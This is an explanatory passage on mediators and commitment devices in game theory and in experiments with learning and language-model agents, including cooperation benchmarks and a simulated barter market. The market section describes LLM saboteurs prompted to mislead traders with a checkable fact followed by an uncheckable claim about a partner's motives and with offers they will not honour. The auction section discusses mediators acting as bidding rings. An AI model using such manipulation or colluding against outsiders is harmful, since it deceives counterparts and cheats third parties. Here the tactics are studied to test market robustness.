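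But the strictest rule fails easily in larger groups. Suppose ten agents play a version in which each contribution gives everyone 0.2, so each agent gets 2 if all contribute. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of failing to delegate, perhaps through a software fault, all ten will delegate only about 60% of the time, and nobody will contribute the rest of the time.

A milder response would preserve some of the gains. If one agent is missing, the mediator can pick four of the remaining nine at random and contribute for them. The outsider gets 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is still less than 2, while the nine delegators average about 1.36 instead of 1. With six contributors, the outsider would get 2.2, and agents would have a reason to leave on purpose. The mediator usually can't tell a fault from a deliberate refusal, so it has to hold back enough to deter refusals even when the cause is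 a fault.

### Reaching the best total

A game is symmetric if all players have the same actions and swapping two players' actions swaps their payoffs without changing anyone else's. In every symmetric game, some mediated equilibrium achieves the highest possible total payoff. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, credit this result to Monderer and Tennenholtz and illustrate it with computing jobs.

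Suppose ten firms each have one job to run on either of two machines. The slow machine always causes a delay of 1.1. The fast one causes no delay unless all ten jobs use it, and then each waits 1. The fast machine is better for each firm whatever the others do, so all ten choose it and the delays total 10. A mediator that only makes recommendations can't change that. A mediator that chooses machines for the firms can send one job, picked at random, to the slow machine and the rest to the fast one, which cuts the total to 1.1 and each firm's expected delay to 0.11. If one firm doesn't delegate, the mediator sends all the other jobs to the fast machine, so that firm waits at least 1 whichever machine it uses. The firm whose job is picked for the slow machine would prefer to switch, but it can't because it has already delegated the choice.

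The general proof also assigns roles at random. Let V be the highest possible total payoff for n players. The mediator picks an outcome with that total and assigns the roles by lot, so each player expects V/n. Suppose some player had a strategy that guaranteed it more than V/n whatever the others did. By symmetry, all n players could use that strategy at once, and their payoffs would add up to more than V, which is impossible. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games of pure conflict, the others therefore have a joint response that holds a lone outsider to V/n or less. The mediator announces that it will play this response if one player does not delegate.

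### Groups that leave together

A mediated equilibrium rules out gains from leaving alone, but two or more players might leave together. Aumann's strong equilibrium, from 1959, excludes this as well. A set of actions a is a strong equilibrium if no group S has a joint alternative b_S for which

uᵢ(b_S, a₋S) > uᵢ(a) for every member i of S.

Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test because both players gain if they switch to cooperation together. Tennenholtz points out in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* that joint delegation passes it, because no joint move would give both players more. He calls a strong equilibrium of the mediated game a strong mediated equilibrium.

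Every symmetric game that is "balanced" has such an equilibrium, with the highest total payoff. A game is balanced if the total can be shared so that no group could do better on its own. In a symmetric game, this roughly means that no group can guarantee its members more than V/n on average.

A weaker result is that any symmetric game has an optimal mediated equilibrium that resists all groups of at most k players if n is divisible by k!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For pairs, n must be even, and the proof is similar to the earlier one. If one pair could guarantee itself more than its share of V, the players could divide into pairs and all do the same, and the total would exceed V. Tennenholtz notes that Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so a mediator could in theory protect an optimal arrangement there against groups of up to five.

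When n is not divisible by k!, the equilibrium may not exist, or may exist only in an unfair form. Suppose three agents each name a partner. If two name each other, they split a payoff of 1 and the third gets nothing. A mediator could choose the pair at random, giving each agent an average of 1/3. But any two agents could leave, name each other and get 1/2 each. The only arrangement that no pair would leave is one that always excludes the same agent.

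### The commitment folk theorem

Players also don't need a central mediator if each can appoint a representative whose move depends on whom the other side appoints. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorce in which each spouse may hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. With the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant for both spouses, just as delegating was in the dataset sale.

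The representative, called a commitment device, has to respond to the other side's device rather than the other side's eventual move, because otherwise the commitments may contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true.

Their theorem covers any game with two players and finitely many actions. For each such game, there is a set of devices whose equilibria give every pair of payoffs that meets two conditions:

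- **Feasible.** Some lottery over the game's outcomes gives these payoffs on average.
- **Individually rational.** Each player gets at least the lowest payoff to which the other can hold it. For player i, this is min max uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ), where the other player chooses σ₋ᵢ to minimise and player i chooses its best reply σᵢ.

The devices are voluntary, so a player may make an ordinary move without committing, and the other side's device can't detect which move that player chose.

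In the proof, each player gives its device a proposed lottery over outcomes, a secret random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two lotteries match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part and use the remaining fraction to draw the outcome. One player can't rig the draw as long as the other picks its number uniformly, because the fraction is then uniform too. If the lotteries differ, each device plays its fallback action, which its owner has drawn from the strategy that holds the other player to its minimum. A player therefore gains nothing by proposing a different lottery.

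Kalai and colleagues apply this to a game in which two players can each fight for a prize or give it up. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give up. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Fighting is dominant, so a mediator that only recommends actions can't improve on 2 each. With commitment devices, the players can hold a fair draw for the prize and average 5 each. If each tossed its own coin, however weighted, they could average at most 3.125 each, because sometimes both would fight and sometimes neither would.

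The theorem extends to more players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate their random choices. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment (2013)* extends it to players with private information, provided their payoffs also give them no reason to misreport what they know. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which players can reach an efficient outcome only if their devices can reveal information depending on the other side's commitment.

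### Which good outcome?

The folk theorem allows so many equilibria that it doesn't predict how the players will divide their gains. In the dataset sale, the marketplace could cooperate for both sides half the time, and otherwise cooperate for the buyer but defect for the seller. The seller would average 2.5 and the buyer 1, which is what the buyer gets from mutual defection, so delegating would still be an equilibrium. Whoever writes the rule can give nearly all the gain to one side and leave the other just enough to take part.

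The players also have to pick the same rule. Kalai and colleagues imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The buyer and seller could usually solve this by talking beforehand, even if nothing they said were binding. Software agents could also talk, but their principals may already have signed up with different services. If the retailer delegates to one marketplace and the data firm to another, each marketplace has only one delegator and so defects, even if both have published identical rules. To cooperate, the marketplaces would have to recognise each other's delegations.

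### Routing and what the mediator can see

The mediators described so far need to know only who delegated. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, compares mediators that have different amounts of information. The best-informed kind works like a router, in that every player's choice passes through it. It can't change the choices of players who don't delegate, but it sees those choices before it acts for the players who do.

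Letting the mediator see the choice of an agent that doesn't delegate helps even in a simple game. Suppose two agents each get a payoff of 1 if they choose the same one of two channels, and 0 otherwise. The mediator picks one channel for both agents if both delegate, and copies the other agent's choice if only one does. An agent that delegates then always gets 1. When only one agent delegates, a mediator that couldn't see the other agent's choice would have to guess it.

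Informed mediators can also handle some differences between players. In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz describe "minimally fair" games, in which all players have the same actions and those who choose the same action get the same payoff. Jobs of different sizes waiting on the same machine are an example. In any such game, an informed routing mediator can produce a strong equilibrium with the max–min fair outcome, which makes the worst-off player as well off as possible.

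They then require delegating to be the best choice for every possible group, whatever everyone else does. The simple rule already meets this stronger requirement in the prisoner's dilemma. In two-player games, a mediator that sees only who delegated can meet it if and only if the game already has an equilibrium in weakly dominant strategies, as the prisoner's dilemma does.

In Chicken, even full information isn't enough to sustain joint delegation. If the mediator at the loading bay sees an outsider pressing ahead, it serves its delegator best by holding back, which earns 2 instead of 0. But if agents know that it will always do this, either one can get 7 by staying out and pressing ahead, which beats the 6 from joint delegation. The mediator can deter this only by committing to press ahead too, which would leave its own client with 0. A principal might reasonably refuse to hand its agent's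 moves to such a service, even though joint delegation depends on that threat.

Road traffic is a harder setting than a computer network. A navigation app could reroute its users around everyone else's choices, but it would have to know other drivers' routes before they set out. In practice, it may learn of those routes only from the congestion they cause.

### Bidding for advertisements

Search engines sell ranked advertising positions by auction, and many advertisers pay another firm to bid for them. Here the mediator needs private information, because only the advertiser knows what a click is worth to it. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore have each delegator report its value to the mediator when it hands over the right to bid. For any set S of delegators, the mediator's rule turns their reports into bids.

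Suppose one ad position brings 100 clicks and a second brings 60. Advertisers A, B and C value a click at $10, $6 and $2. In a next-price auction, each winner pays the bid just below its own. If all three bid their true values, A pays $6 a click and makes a profit of 100 × $4 = $400. Honest bidding is not an equilibrium, because A would do better to bid $5 and take the second position at $2 a click, for a profit of 60 × $8 = $480.

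The mediator aims for the prices of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays for the loss it causes the others. Without A, B would move up and gain 40 clicks worth $240, and C would gain 60 clicks worth $120. A should therefore pay $360, or $3.60 a click. B displaces only C, so it should pay $120, or $2 a click. If all three delegate, the mediator bids $10 for A, $3.60 for B and $2 for C, and the ordinary next-price auction charges A and B these prices.

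If someone stays out, the mediator can bid the reported values of those who remain. If A left, it would face bids of $6 and $2 and could make at most $480, compared with $640 through the mediator. B would make $240 whether it left or stayed, and C would win nothing in either case. Lying to the mediator doesn't help either, because under VCG prices an advertiser does best to report its true value. These conclusions hold whatever the others' values are, as long as the others delegate and report honestly, so the mediator doesn't need to estimate how likely each value is. It needs to know who is taking part in the auction, but it doesn't have to see the bid of anyone who stays out.

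A mediator could also discourage outsiders by bidding enormous sums against them, but its clients might then win at a ruinous price. Ashlagi and colleagues think this unrealistic, so they require that an honest delegator never lose money, whatever the other advertisers do. They prove that mediators meeting this condition can produce VCG outcomes in next-price auctions and in auctions where winners pay a bid further down the list. When winners pay their own bids, such mediators cannot do this in general, but they can if the auction breaks ties in favour of the earlier bid.

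### Unequal players

The proof for symmetric games relied on everyone being able to swap roles. Davis and colleagues show what can go wrong when they can't. A small job of size 1 and a large job of size 2.41 can each use a fast or a slow machine. The delay on the fast machine equals the total size of the jobs on it, and the delay on the slow machine is 3.83 times that size. When each delay is weighted by job size, the best arrangement puts the large job on the fast machine and the small job on the slow one, where its delay is 3.83.

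The small job's owner won't delegate on those terms. If the owner stays out and uses the fast machine, the job waits at most 3.41, even with the large job beside it. The mediator can't threaten anything worse, since moving the large job away would leave the fast machine free. The best mediated equilibrium is therefore about 21% worse than the best arrangement. Davis and colleagues prove that this is the largest possible gap for two jobs and two machines whose delays grow in proportion to load. When delays can grow in other ways and jobs differ in size, the worst-case guarantee for mediators is no better than for Nash equilibria.

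Payments could close the gap in this example. The large job's owner gains enough from having the fast machine to itself that it could compensate the small job's owner, but the mediator would need to control payments as well as moves.

### Acting outside the delegation

In all these results, a player that delegates cannot take back its move. In the dataset sale, though, the retailer might let the marketplace release its $800 and then have its bank reverse the payment. It would get careful labels for free, earning the payoff of 3 for defecting against a cooperator.

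Suppose such an attempt succeeds with probability e, and that otherwise the marketplace notices in time and treats the retailer as having stayed out. The retailer expects 3e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 2e from cheating and 2 from honest delegation, so it does better by cheating if e is above 1/2. The seller has reason to worry even when e is well below 1/2, because it can't see how reliable the marketplace's control is. A principal with several agents can also get around the rule by having one delegate and another act independently under a different name.

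The other side must also be able to see that a player has delegated. Kalai and colleagues describe a disagreement among economists over whether delegation has an effect when nobody else can observe it. Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that it could not really change a game's equilibrium, while Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it could change payoffs drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium. With a published, checkable record of who has delegated, agents that have never dealt with each other would not have to rely on either view.

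### Collusion against outsiders

The players' highest total payoff may come at the expense of someone outside the game. In the advertising example, the mediator could bid $2.01 for B instead of $3.60. The positions would stay the same, but A would pay $201 instead of $360, and the search engine's revenue would fall from $480 to $321. Ashlagi and colleagues acknowledge that economists call such coordination a bidding ring, but suggest that a search engine may still gain in the long run if its advertisers are more satisfied.

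*Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2019) finds that when one agency bids for several advertisers in the same auction, the result can be collusion that lowers revenue and gives positions to the wrong advertisers. This can happen in both the next-price auctions that Google used and the VCG auctions that Facebook used, though the VCG auction still yields more revenue than the next-price auction.

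Price competition between shops raises the same problem. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a harmless-looking promise by every seller to match any competitor's price can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for all of them. Two retailers deciding whether to keep prices high face much the same payoffs as the buyer and seller of the dataset, but their customers pay for the cooperation, so a mediator that reliably moved both retailers to the outcome worth 2 each would be running a cartel.

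## Experiments with learning agents and language models

The theory of delegation describes what players do if they understand a mediator's rule and expect the others to understand it too. An AI agent has to reach that understanding by trial and error, or by reading the rule and reasoning about it. The early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and more often repeats the actions that brought high rewards. Such agents act almost at random at first, so a mediator has to attract them while few others delegate.

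### A mediator that does not punish

McAleer and colleagues found that learning agents tend to avoid a mediator that punishes agents for not delegating to it. In their restaurant-booking game, when a single agent doesn't delegate, the punishing mediator sends all its own clients to that agent's restaurant, which has too few tables for them. Early in training, at least one agent nearly always stays out, so the agents that try delegating also do badly and learn to stop.

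Their alternative, the Pareto mediator, asks each agent what action it would take by itself and whether it delegates. The mediator works out what each agent would get if all the named actions went ahead. It then looks for actions that give its clients the highest total payoff without leaving any client worse off than under the named actions. In the dataset sale, if both sides name "defect" and delegate, the mediator raises each side's payoff from 1 to 2. If the seller names "cooperate" and the buyer names "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because every other outcome would give the buyer less than 3. Each side therefore does best by naming "defect".

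The fallbacks can also deter agents from withdrawing without a threat from the mediator. At the loading bay, both agents can delegate and name "press ahead" as their fallback, and the mediator then makes both hold back for 6 each. If one agent withdrew, the other would press ahead, and the agent that withdrew could get at most 2. Delegating an action is never worse than taking it directly when there are two players, but it can be worse when there are more.

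In a simulated world where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, two agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time and earned much more than they did without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator. The restaurant game, which used ratings from the review site Yelp, also tested a mediator that misjudged the diners. When diners' private tastes outweighed what the mediator knew, the voluntary mediator achieved a higher total payoff than a central planner with the same information, because diners could decline its choices.

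### Training the mediator alongside the agents

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mediator at the same time as the agents. The mediator acts for agents that commit to it, and it learns how to play for every group that might commit. The agents share no rewards or network weights, so each cooperates only if doing so benefits it individually.

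The simplest version rewards the mediator with the total payoff of the agents that commit. This reward was enough in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where each agent learned to commit with a probability of about 96%. The mediator learned to cooperate when both agents had committed and to defect on behalf of an agent that committed alone.

Agents learn not to commit to the same mediator if the highest total comes at their expense. In one game, mutual cooperation gives two agents 2 each and mutual defection gives them 1 each. The second agent can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 and leaves the second with nothing. The sacrifice has the highest total, so the mediator chooses it in most games where both agents commit. The second agent would do better by defecting on its own, and after training it committed only 0.2% of the time.

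The same mediator also encourages free-riding in public-goods games, as any overly generous rule does. In a three-player version, a common fund doubles contributions, and the mediator contributes for its clients whenever at least two players commit. Once two have committed, the third gains 4/3 by staying out but only 1 by joining. With ten players, the agents committed only 16% of the time and ended up with almost none of the possible gain.

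Ivanov and colleagues fix both failures by adding constraints to the mediator's training. Let C be the group that commits, and let Vᵢ(C) be the total reward that agent i can expect from then on. The mediator has to satisfy two conditions, on average over the groups that form:

- **Incentive compatibility.** An agent inside the group gets at least what it would get by leaving: Vᵢ(C) ≥ Vᵢ(C∖i).
- **Encouragement.** An agent outside the group gets no more than it would get by joining: Vᵢ(C∪i) ≥ Vᵢ(C).

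During training, each condition has a weight that rises while the mediator is breaking the condition and falls when there is room to spare. Write rⱼ for agent j's reward, λᵢ for the weight on agent i's incentive compatibility and μⱼ for the weight on outsider j's encouragement. When the mediator chooses a move for agent i, it tries to maximise

Σ rⱼ (over the group) + λᵢrᵢ − Σ μⱼrⱼ (over the outsiders).

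The last term makes the mediator contribute less often when an agent stays out, rather than fining that agent. In the three-player game, the mediator should contribute for two clients with probability 0.75, because the outsider then gets 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator learned a probability of 0.77. The agents' payoff rose from 65% of the maximum to 89%, and in a version with 25 players it rose from 1% to 82%. In the game with a sacrifice, the mediator learned to sacrifice the second agent about 40% of the time and to cooperate otherwise. This gives the second agent about 1.2, slightly more than it gets from mutual defection, and both agents committed at least 98% of the time.

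### How long a commitment lasts

In a game with many moves, a mediator also needs a rule for how long each delegation lasts, which Ivanov and colleagues call the commitment window. With a window of k steps, an agent may commit only at every k-th step. If it does, the mediator plays for it until the window closes.

A two-step game shows why the length of a commitment matters. Mutual defection gives both agents 0 at each step. Mutual cooperation gives the first agent −1 and the second agent 4 at the first step, then gives each agent 2 at the second. If the agents choose again at each step, the first agent refuses to commit at the first step. If one commitment covers both steps, it expects a total of −1 + 2 = 1 and commits. In training, its probability of committing at the first step was 1% when commitments lasted one step and 99% when they lasted two.

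A longer window makes a mediator's task easier because the mediator can balance a client's losses at one step against gains at another. In a ten-round public-goods game with three players, the mediator with both constraints achieved 48% of the maximum payoff when agents could leave after every round and 99% when they committed for the whole game. With the long window, even the mediator without constraints achieved 96%. But a principal that accepts a long window cannot take back control if the mediator plays badly.

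The method would be hard to apply between firms. To estimate what an agent would get inside and outside the group, the mediator needs every agent's observations and rewards during training, and competitors would not normally share these.

### Language models that design their own mediators

Language models can read a mediator's rule and respond to it without further training. In the CoopEval benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues measured how well models use four mechanisms that can each, in theory, support full cooperation: repeated play with the same partner, reputation, mediation and contracts. Without any of these mechanisms, newer models nearly always defected.

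The six models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public-goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller that named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each wants to undercut the other until both name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money while the other decides whether to share the returns.

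For mediation, each model first proposed a rule for which action the mediator would play for its clients if one, two or three players delegated. The models then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Finally, each model chose one of its ordinary actions or delegated to the mediator, or assigned probabilities to several of these options.

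The models chose contracts, which attach payments to actions, by the same kind of vote. A contract took effect only if every player signed. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions in all. They put the payoffs on a common scale, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
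|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the history of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column is calculated from the recorded games, assuming that each model's behaviour stays fixed while users gradually move to the models that earn more. If a model's share of the population is x and its average payoff against the current population is u, each step multiplies x by e^(0.1u) and then rescales all the shares so that they add up to 1. Over the 1,000 steps that Tewolde and colleagues ran, a lasting advantage of 0.1 points multiplies one model's share relative to another's by about 22,000, so the weaker models almost disappear.

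Without a mechanism, this selection removes the cooperators, because defectors earn more against them. With mediation or contracts, it removes the models that fail to use the mechanism, so the scores of about 1.0 apply to a population in which users have abandoned the weaker models. The scores of 0.70 and 0.80 may be more realistic for an open market where some firms keep using cheap or old models.

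Contracts were not ahead of mediation everywhere. Putting the results for each game on the same scale shows that nearly all of the difference comes from the one game with three players:

| Game | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Public-goods game (three players) | 0.47 | 0.88 |

Contracts also divided the gains less evenly, so one principal can lose even when the group's average is high. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have received under full cooperation, because other players paid it. Claude averaged 0.56. In the public-goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly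 nice" under contracts.

### Why the weaker models did not delegate

Under mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 and the Qwen model 0.58, while the other four averaged between 0.76 and 0.87. The low scores were partly due to the rules the models proposed. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, joint delegation was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators. The share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, where many of GPT-4o's proposals failed this test. The Qwen model also designed poor mediators for the traveller's dilemma, as did GPT-5.2 for the public-goods game.

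A mediator can fail by cooperating too readily. Tewolde and colleagues publish one example prompt in which the winning mediator for a two-player game plays the same action whether one player or both delegate to it. If that action is "cooperate" in a prisoner's dilemma, delegating is the same as cooperating, so a selfish player should defect.

Bad designs often lost the vote, however. In most games, at least one proposal won the approval of every player 70% to 90% of the time. The larger problem was that GPT-4o and the Qwen model did not consistently delegate even to the winning mediator. GPT-4o's written reasoning often focused on uncertainty about the other players or on the value of trying different actions. In some cases it identified delegating as the dominant choice and still spread its probability over several actions to "stay unpredictable". Being unpredictable only makes cooperation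 less likely in a single game with a mediator that protects its clients, unlike in a game such as poker, where an opponent can exploit a pattern.

The choice was simpler under a contract than with a mediator, because once all the players had signed a good contract, the cooperative action gave a higher payoff whatever the others did. Delegating to a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma is only weakly dominant, so a model has to work out that delegating loses nothing if the other player defects and gains if the other player delegates.

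Each failure did more harm in the public-goods game. If every combination of the six models is equally common, a pair includes GPT-4o or the Qwen model 56% of the time, and a group of three does so 70% of the time. Under a strict mediator, one missing player ends cooperation for all three, whereas a signed contract still rewards the other two for cooperating if the third makes a mistake.

Simpler choices do not always favour contracts, though. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too, so the players need only coordinate. Mediation did better than contracts in this game, and contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and the Qwen model.

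### A market with defectors

A single game with known payoffs leaves out much of ordinary trade, including bargaining, gossip and repeated dealings with the same partners. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared mechanisms in a simulated 200-round barter market. Its 18 agents all used the language model DeepSeek-V3 and were instructed to maximise their own utility, with no obligation to cooperate.

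Each agent can make one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two. If it makes two units, swaps them for one unit of each of the other goods and consumes both, it earns 6 − 2 = 4. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Goods spoil at 20% a round, which discourages hoarding. Agents trade only with a fixed set of neighbours unless the mechanism lets them change partners. They can always send messages and see a record of each partner's past behaviour.

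After round 50, programs that always defect began to join the market. Four arrived at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight at round 151, so that they made up 16 of the 34 traders at the end. Ng and Shen measured the average utility of the original agents, which they call honest, and added it up over the rounds:

| Condition | Rounds 1–50, no added defectors | Rounds 151–200, 16 defectors | All 200 rounds |
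|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Automatic regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator acts on single trades. The agents vote on its rule at the start, and afterwards either party to a trade can delegate that trade to the mediator. If both do, the simulation carries out the exchange, so neither can take the other's goods without handing over its own. The service is free. Agents used it for 58% of their trades, and the lead of mediation over communication alone grew from 41 points in the first 50 rounds to 124 in the last 50.

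Contracts worked less well. An agent could propose delivery terms with a penalty of 6 for breach, and the other could sign, refuse or let the offer lapse. Agents drew up 4,817 contracts, rejected or ignored about 30% of them, and broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due. Ng and Shen argue that the agents saw the penalty as a risk, and that the extra steps gave them more chances to refuse. Ng and Shen also point to low trading volume, with 2,717 trades under contracts and 12,563 under communication alone. Low volume can't be the whole explanation, since mediation produced the highest utility with only 8,330 trades, and contracts kept 93% of the baseline's utility with about a fifth of its trades.

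### The complaints court

The court was meant to help after a trade had gone wrong. A victim paid a fee of 1 to file a complaint, and an adjudicator checked it against the public record of trades. A guilty defendant paid 5, of which the victim received 3. If the complaint failed, the agent that filed it paid a further 2. Filing therefore left a victim 2 better off if it won and 3 worse off if it lost.

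Ng and Shen say the fee and the risk of a fine deterred agents from complaining, so defectors rarely faced a complaint. But the adjudicator worked from an accurate record, so real victims should have had little reason to fear the fine for false complaints. The compensation may also have been unattractive, because it was fixed at the value of one consumed unit, however much the defector had taken.

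The larger puzzle is that agents earned less with the court even before any defectors had joined. In the first 50 rounds, the average agent earned 206 with the court and 318 without it. If agents hardly used the court, the market should have worked much as it did with communication alone.

The fees can't account for the gap either, unless agents used the court constantly. A successful complaint takes 1 from the victim in fees and 5 from the defendant and returns 3, so the agents as a group lose 3. A failed complaint also costs 3. The 18 agents each fell short by 112, or about 2,000 in total, and losing that much in fees would take more than 670 complaints in 50 rounds, about 13 a round. Ng and Shen don't report the number of complaints. Perhaps the option to complain made the agents more suspicious and they traded less, or this run just went badly. The same doubt applies to the condition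 in which agents could pay to punish others. Ng and Shen say it came last because agents left the punishing to others, but that would not explain why it trailed communication alone from the start.

### Attacks on the market

Ng and Shen then replaced the fixed defectors with saboteurs run by the same language model. The saboteurs still broke every trade automatically, but could now also send messages to damage the market. Ng and Shen wrote six versions of the saboteurs' instructions, revising each in light of the last, and tested them against mediation.

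The sixth version was the most harmful. Its saboteurs mentioned a real trade that the listener could check, then added a claim about motives that the listener could not check, such as that a regular partner was saving its best deals for someone else. They also flooded the market with attractive offers they would not honour. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades among honest agents fell by 28.5% compared with the run against simple defectors. Over all 200 rounds, honest agents' utility fell by 13.3%, from 1556 to 1350, though it stayed positive throughout.

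The first version raised utility by 14%, to 1773, instead of lowering it. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs accidentally gave honest agents more chances to trade. The next four versions lowered utility by between 2.4% and 6.7%.

Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not defeat it. They call a mechanism robust if, under the strongest attack, honest agents do better with it than they would in the same market under the same attack without it. But they ran the attacks only with mediation in place, so they can't make that comparison. The saboteurs were also told to vote for a mediator that would expose its clients, but the agents had already chosen the mediator's rule in round 1, before any saboteur joined. The attacks therefore tested whether lies could stop honest agents from trading with each other, but not what would happen if the mediator had a bad rule or an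 attacker controlled it.

### How much one run can show

Every figure in the marketplace study comes from a single run. The trading network is random, the model's answers vary, and an early defection can affect many later trades, so a second run of the same condition might give a quite different total. Ng and Shen acknowledge this and call for repeated runs.

In the attack tests, the first set of instructions raised utility by 217 points and the last lowered it by 206. Mediation's lead over the second-best mechanism was similar, at 204 points. Either attack may have had a real effect, but without repeated runs nobody can tell how much of these differences is chance. The 79-point gap between contracts and communication alone is even weaker evidence. Mediation's 347-point lead over communication alone is harder to dismiss because it is larger and grew in every period.

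Honest agents' utility under mediation also rose each time more defectors arrived. Ng and Shen treat this as a sign of recovery under pressure, but it could equally mean that the agents traded better as they learned about their partners. A 200-round run with no defectors would help separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include one.

The conditions also differed in ways that favoured mediation. The mediator charged nothing and never made a mistake, while the court charged a fee and acted only after the loss. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of prevention from the effects of free mediation and perfect enforcement. A fairer test would include a fee for mediation, make some mediated exchanges fail, and vary the court's fees and compensation.

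The instructions also helped mediation. The prompt for designing a mediator included a finished example of one, which carried out the trade if both parties delegated and cancelled it if only one did. A later prompt described delegation as the agents' "strongest tool against defection". In CoopEval, the models were given a description of how the mediator worked and decided for themselves whether it was useful.

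### Why the two studies rank contracts differently

Contracts did slightly better than mediation in CoopEval but much worse in the marketplace study. Every trade in the market had two parties, so the closest comparison is with CoopEval's two-player dilemmas, where mediation and contracts scored almost the same. The results differ mainly on contracts rather than mediation, and the two studies used the term "contracts" for quite different arrangements.

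In CoopEval, the players signed one contract that covered the whole game, and the payments followed automatically. In the market, agents had to propose, review and sign a new contract for each trade. The penalty was also fixed at 6, the value of two consumed units, so an agent that had promised more than two units might gain by keeping them. Ng and Shen do not say how many breaches were deliberate and how many came from agents that had promised goods they no longer had.

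Contracts also had less room to improve outcomes in the market. Without a mechanism, CoopEval's models earned almost none of the gains from cooperation, so even a clumsy contract could help. The market's agents already had a reason to behave well, because they met the same partners repeatedly and remembered who had cheated them. Two honest traders gained nothing from a contract but still had to go through its steps. The choice of model may also matter, since Ng and Shen tested only DeepSeek-V3, which CoopEval did not include.

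### Later experiments

No one appears to have published a replication of either study by early December 2026, but two other experiments are relevant to the disagreement. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that language models negotiate for themselves. Two players cross a board of coloured squares, and each must give up a chip of the right colour to enter a square. On many boards, at least one player cannot reach the goal without the other's chips. A player may promise to supply chips for the other's later moves, but without a contract it can break that promise.

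The players negotiate once, before anyone moves, and have up to eight turns to agree. In one version, a program transfers the promised chips, and a player that cannot supply them scores zero. In another, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and a separate language model reads the negotiation at each turn to decide whether it covers the move. In the last version, the players agree to share points at the end. Wyse and colleagues found that the models can do better with such contracts than with ordinary trading. That fits the view that contracts failed in the market because of how they worked there, rather than because language models cannot use them.

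In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested seven models in simulated bank runs, debt crises and crowdfunding campaigns. In the bank run, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money. The bank can survive if most of them stay, but each withdrawal forces it to sell assets at a loss and gives the others more reason to leave. With no mechanism, the bank failed in 77% of the simulations.

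Each of the three remedies let agents bind themselves to stay, though none involved a mediator that acts for its clients. The bank could pay depositors for a binding promise, ask them for an unpaid promise that they could end after giving notice, or let them form a coalition of their own. Coalitions worked best in the bank runs, where they cut failures to 26%, and in crowdfunding. Unpaid agreements organised by the borrower worked best in the debt crises. Paying for promises was never the best remedy, and it attracted about half as many early commitments as either of the others.

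Fu and colleagues ran each combination of model, setting and remedy five times, and their rankings still changed from one setting to the next. The same model played every role in each run, so they did not test whether a coalition would hold together if some of its members used a weaker model. Mediation did worst in CoopEval when some agents used a weaker model.

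## Replacing the mediator with cryptography, hardware or a model

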